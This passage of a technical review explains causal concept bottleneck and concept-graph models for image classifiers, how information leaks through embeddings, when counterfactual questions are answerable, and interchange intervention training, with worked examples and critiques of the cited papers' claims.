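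Embeddings let more information reach the label without passing through the named concepts. In the portrait example, the label's weights come from an embedding of the whole image. Suppose the program returns weights of 0.5 and 1 for people with hats and −0.5 and −1 for people without. Two smiling people with the same cheekbones then get labels of 2 and −2, or probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The hat alone causes this difference, even though the equation includes only smiling and cheekbones.

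De Felice and colleagues prove that their model can approximate any function from image to label, whatever its graph. In their tests on the five artificial networks, the graph hardly affected accuracy. They randomly reversed, added or removed arrows, and accuracy with 100% of the arrows altered was at most 1.6 percentage points lower than with 5% altered. They present this as robustness to a wrong graph. It also means that good accuracy is not evidence that the graph is right, or that the label depends much on the graph.

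Another of their tests suggests how much information can leak. They removed every concept from the lung-disease data except smoking and the label, breathlessness. An ordinary linear bottleneck model then got 56.0% of the labels right, while the causally reliable model got 70.8%, almost matching the network without concepts (71.0%). Smoking was the only other concept left, so the extra accuracy of about 15 points came from information that wasn't in any named concept.

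Training provides some protection, because the researchers randomly replaced predicted concepts with their correct values, which encourages the program to respond to concept values. However, the correct values always match the image, so training includes no examples of what the label should be when an intervention sets a concept to a value that contradicts the image.

Leakage also weakens the fairness test. The researchers invented a hiring manager who considers applicants "qualified" if they are attractive, or wear both lipstick and heavy make-up. An applicant "should be hired" if they are qualified and have a pointy nose, which the role requires. The researchers fixed "qualified" and measured the Causal Concept Effect of "attractive" on the hiring decision. It was 0.0% in their model, compared with 21.9% in a linear bottleneck model and 14.8% in the stochastic bottleneck model.

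The zero follows from the design because the only path from "attractive" to the decision runs through "qualified". But Goyal and colleagues defined the effect by changing pictures, and this test changes a value inside the program. The embedding for the decision still comes from the applicant's face. To find out whether attractiveness matters, somebody would have to edit the face, keep all the named concepts fixed and see whether the decision changes.

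### Learning the graph together with the classifier

*Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) shares two authors with the previous work but aims instead for a graph of how the model reaches its predictions, whether or not the world works the same way. In the paper's example, a model might predict smoking from lung cancer and a heart attack from smoking. It could predict well even though smoking actually causes lung cancer.

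Their program learns the arrows during training, and every concept can serve as a label. It keeps two copies of each concept. It predicts the first copies from the image, and then predicts each second copy from the first copies of the other concepts, along with an embedding. A table A records the strength of each possible arrow. The program deletes weak arrows and adds a penalty for circles:

penalty = Tr((I + (β/k) A∘A)^k) − k.

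Here k is the number of concepts, A∘A squares each entry of the table, I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and Tr adds up the diagonal. With two concepts, a β of 2 and arrows of strength 1, the diagonal adds up to 2 and the penalty is 0 if only one concept points to the other. If each points to the other, the diagonal adds up to 4 and the penalty is 2. After training, the program can compute the concepts one after another along the arrows.

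The model lost little accuracy by using a graph. Its average accuracy over all concepts and the label was 78.2% on CelebA portraits, compared with 79.6% for a network without a graph and 79.0% for an ordinary bottleneck model. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the respective figures were 93.3%, 94.9% and 92.2%. After seven corrections on CelebA, the model's accuracy on the remaining variables rose by about 15 percentage points. The models without a graph needed corrections to all the concepts for a similar gain.

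Blocking a path by fixing the concepts between a cause and its effect reduced the effect to zero in all four collections, while 98 to 100% of it remained in the ordinary bottleneck model. As in the hiring test, the structure guarantees the zero effect for values inside the program.

Some of the learned arrows are plausible, such as the one from "beak" to "bird". For the portraits, the model predicts "wearing lipstick" directly from "attractive". But in one counterfactual example, switching lipstick on changes a portrait from "not attractive" to "attractive". A graph without cycles cannot contain both effects, so the two examples must come from different trained models or from a graph that kept a cycle. If they come from different models, retraining can reverse an arrow that a reader has used as an explanation.

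Dominici and colleagues state that the learned graph represents the model's inference and is not suitable for understanding the data. They try to limit leakage by training the second step with the correct labels in place of the first copies. But each first copy also comes with embeddings computed from the image, so unnamed information can still leak.

### If the person had not smiled

An intervention inside a concept model always produces a number, but that number may not be the answer to the user's question. In *From Black-box to Causal-box*, Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim ask when a model's answer to a "what if" question about a particular picture follows from the available data. They call a class of models causally interpretable for a question if any two models in the class that fit the data equally well give the same answer.

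Consider a picture of a smiling man with high cheekbones and a classifier that outputs "attractive" if it has at least one of these two features. Would the output still be "attractive" if he had not smiled? That depends on whether his cheekbones would still look high. In the data, 60% of smiling people and 30% of others have high cheekbones. Two rules fit these figures:

- Under the first rule, two unrelated factors are at work. One gives people high cheekbones when they smile, with probability 0.6, and the other when they do not, with probability 0.3.
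- Under the second rule, everybody needs a certain bone structure, which has probability 0.6. People who are not smiling also need a second factor, which has probability 0.5, and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

The picture shows that the man has high cheekbones when he smiles. Under the first rule, this provides no information about how he looks when he isn't smiling, so the answer is 0.3. (The report prints 0.2, but its own probabilities give 0.3.) Under the second, he must have the bone structure, so the answer is 0.5. Both rules fit the same graph and the same data, so knowing the correct graph is not enough to determine the answer. Bjøru and colleagues dealt with this kind of uncertainty by giving an interval.

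Hwang and colleagues prove exactly when the problem disappears. A model can answer a question about changing a concept if it uses only that concept and others that do not depend on it causally. For a question about smiling, the classifier may use smiling and gender but must ignore cheekbones. Nobody needs the full graph to apply this rule, only a list of what smiling affects. The answer is then

P(new label | image) = Σ_t P(label | changed concept, other concepts in t) × P(t | image),

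where t runs over the possible combinations of the concepts used. Suppose that a face without a smile gets the label "attractive" with probability 0.3 for men and 0.5 for women, and that the image is 90% likely to show a man. The answer is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.32.

This avoids the problem because, if the classifier cannot use cheekbones, it no longer matters how they would have changed, and the direct and total effects of smiling on the label coincide. However, the classifier becomes less accurate. Hwang and colleagues prove that adding concepts to a classifier can only reduce the number of questions it can be used to answer. For any set of questions, there is a single largest set of concepts that keeps them all answerable.

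The test of the theory used 60,000 pictures of coloured digits, some with a bar at the top. Whether the digit was below 5 affected both its colour and the bar. In the graph, digit and colour are merely correlated, while the bar depends on the digit. The classifier that used all three features was the most accurate, but its estimates of what would happen with a different digit were far off. A classifier that used only digit and colour estimated this correctly. All the classifiers correctly estimated the effect of changing the colour, which affects neither the digit nor the bar.

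On CelebA, the classifier that used only smiling and gender consistently predicted higher attractiveness with a smile, while classifiers that also used cheekbones or an open mouth often did not. Hwang and colleagues note that the first result agrees with common sense. This agreement is weak support, because the classifier's final step is a linear formula with two inputs, so any positive weight for smiling means that a smile raises everyone's score.

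The theory also applies to models that combine concepts with the image itself. Hwang and colleagues show that such hybrids can never be used to answer these questions from the data, because a person who had not smiled would have produced a different image. The two models with built-in graphs appear to fall into this group, since their embeddings come from the image. We can use them to compute what happens when somebody changes a concept and leaves the embeddings alone, but that is not the same as finding what they would have output for a picture of the same man with a straight face.

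### Training a network to follow a given causal model

Interchange intervention training changes what a network learns from without changing its design. Researchers can look for causal structure in a trained network by copying part of its internal state from one run to another, but they have to guess which part represents which variable. If they guess wrong, they can miss structure that is there, as the Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2022) therefore assigns a part of the network to each variable in advance and trains the network until copying those parts has the right effect.

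The image test used pictures made of four handwritten digits, one of which is a pointer that determines which of the others is the label. The causal model identifies all four digits and then uses the pointer to select one of the others. The researchers assigned a part of the internal state of an 18-layer ResNet to each digit.

Suppose the pointer selects the top right corner, which shows a 7. The program copies the part for the top right digit from a run on another picture, where that digit is a 3. According to the causal model, the output should now be 3, so training pushes the network towards 3. If the program instead copies the part for an unselected corner, the output should remain 7. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* also copies between different corners, because all four parts are supposed to represent the same kind of thing.

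This training discourages leakage. If the part of the network assigned to the top right digit also contained information about the pointer, copying it could make the network read the wrong corner, and training would penalise the error. If the training loss reaches zero, the given causal model is guaranteed to be a correct simplified description of the network. In the digit test and two language tests, the method performed better than adding training data or training the network on several tasks at once, and it produced networks that followed the causal model more closely.

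The method needs a causal model that gives the right answer after every swap. The researchers had a complete rule for the label in the pointer task, but nobody has a rule for classifying bird photographs that gives the species of a gull with a sparrow's bill. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) applies the method to people with type 1 diabetes, and also has to start from a causal graph and a decision about which part of the network represents each node.

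### Wrong graphs and other classifiers

All these methods except that of Dominici and colleagues depend on having a correct graph, or part of one. De Felice and colleagues' search assumes that no common causes are missing, and they leave hidden confounders for future work. They also acknowledge that biases in the data or background knowledge can make the system less reliable. A language model trained on many texts linking two concepts may orient an arrow that should not exist, and querying it ten times will not help if it makes the same mistake each time.

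Somebody could also choose a wrong graph on purpose. *Causal Inference with Deep Causal Graphs* (2020) warns that malicious actors might use one to conceal bias in their algorithms. Embeddings would make this easy. A company could draw a hiring graph with no path from gender to the decision, and when an auditor changed "gender" inside the program, it would report an effect of exactly zero. If the embedding carried information about gender from the photograph, the program could still treat men and women differently. To detect this, the auditor would have to test the program with edited photographs, as with any other classifier.

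A built-in graph also explains only the classifier that contains it. Dominici and colleagues criticise methods such as DiConStruct, which train a second model to imitate an existing classifier, because two models can make the same predictions in different ways. They argue that a model with its own graph avoids this problem. A hospital could replace its existing classifier with one that has a graph, and the accuracy figures suggest that the new classifier may be almost as accurate. But its graph would not explain why the old classifier labelled a patient's scan "tumour".
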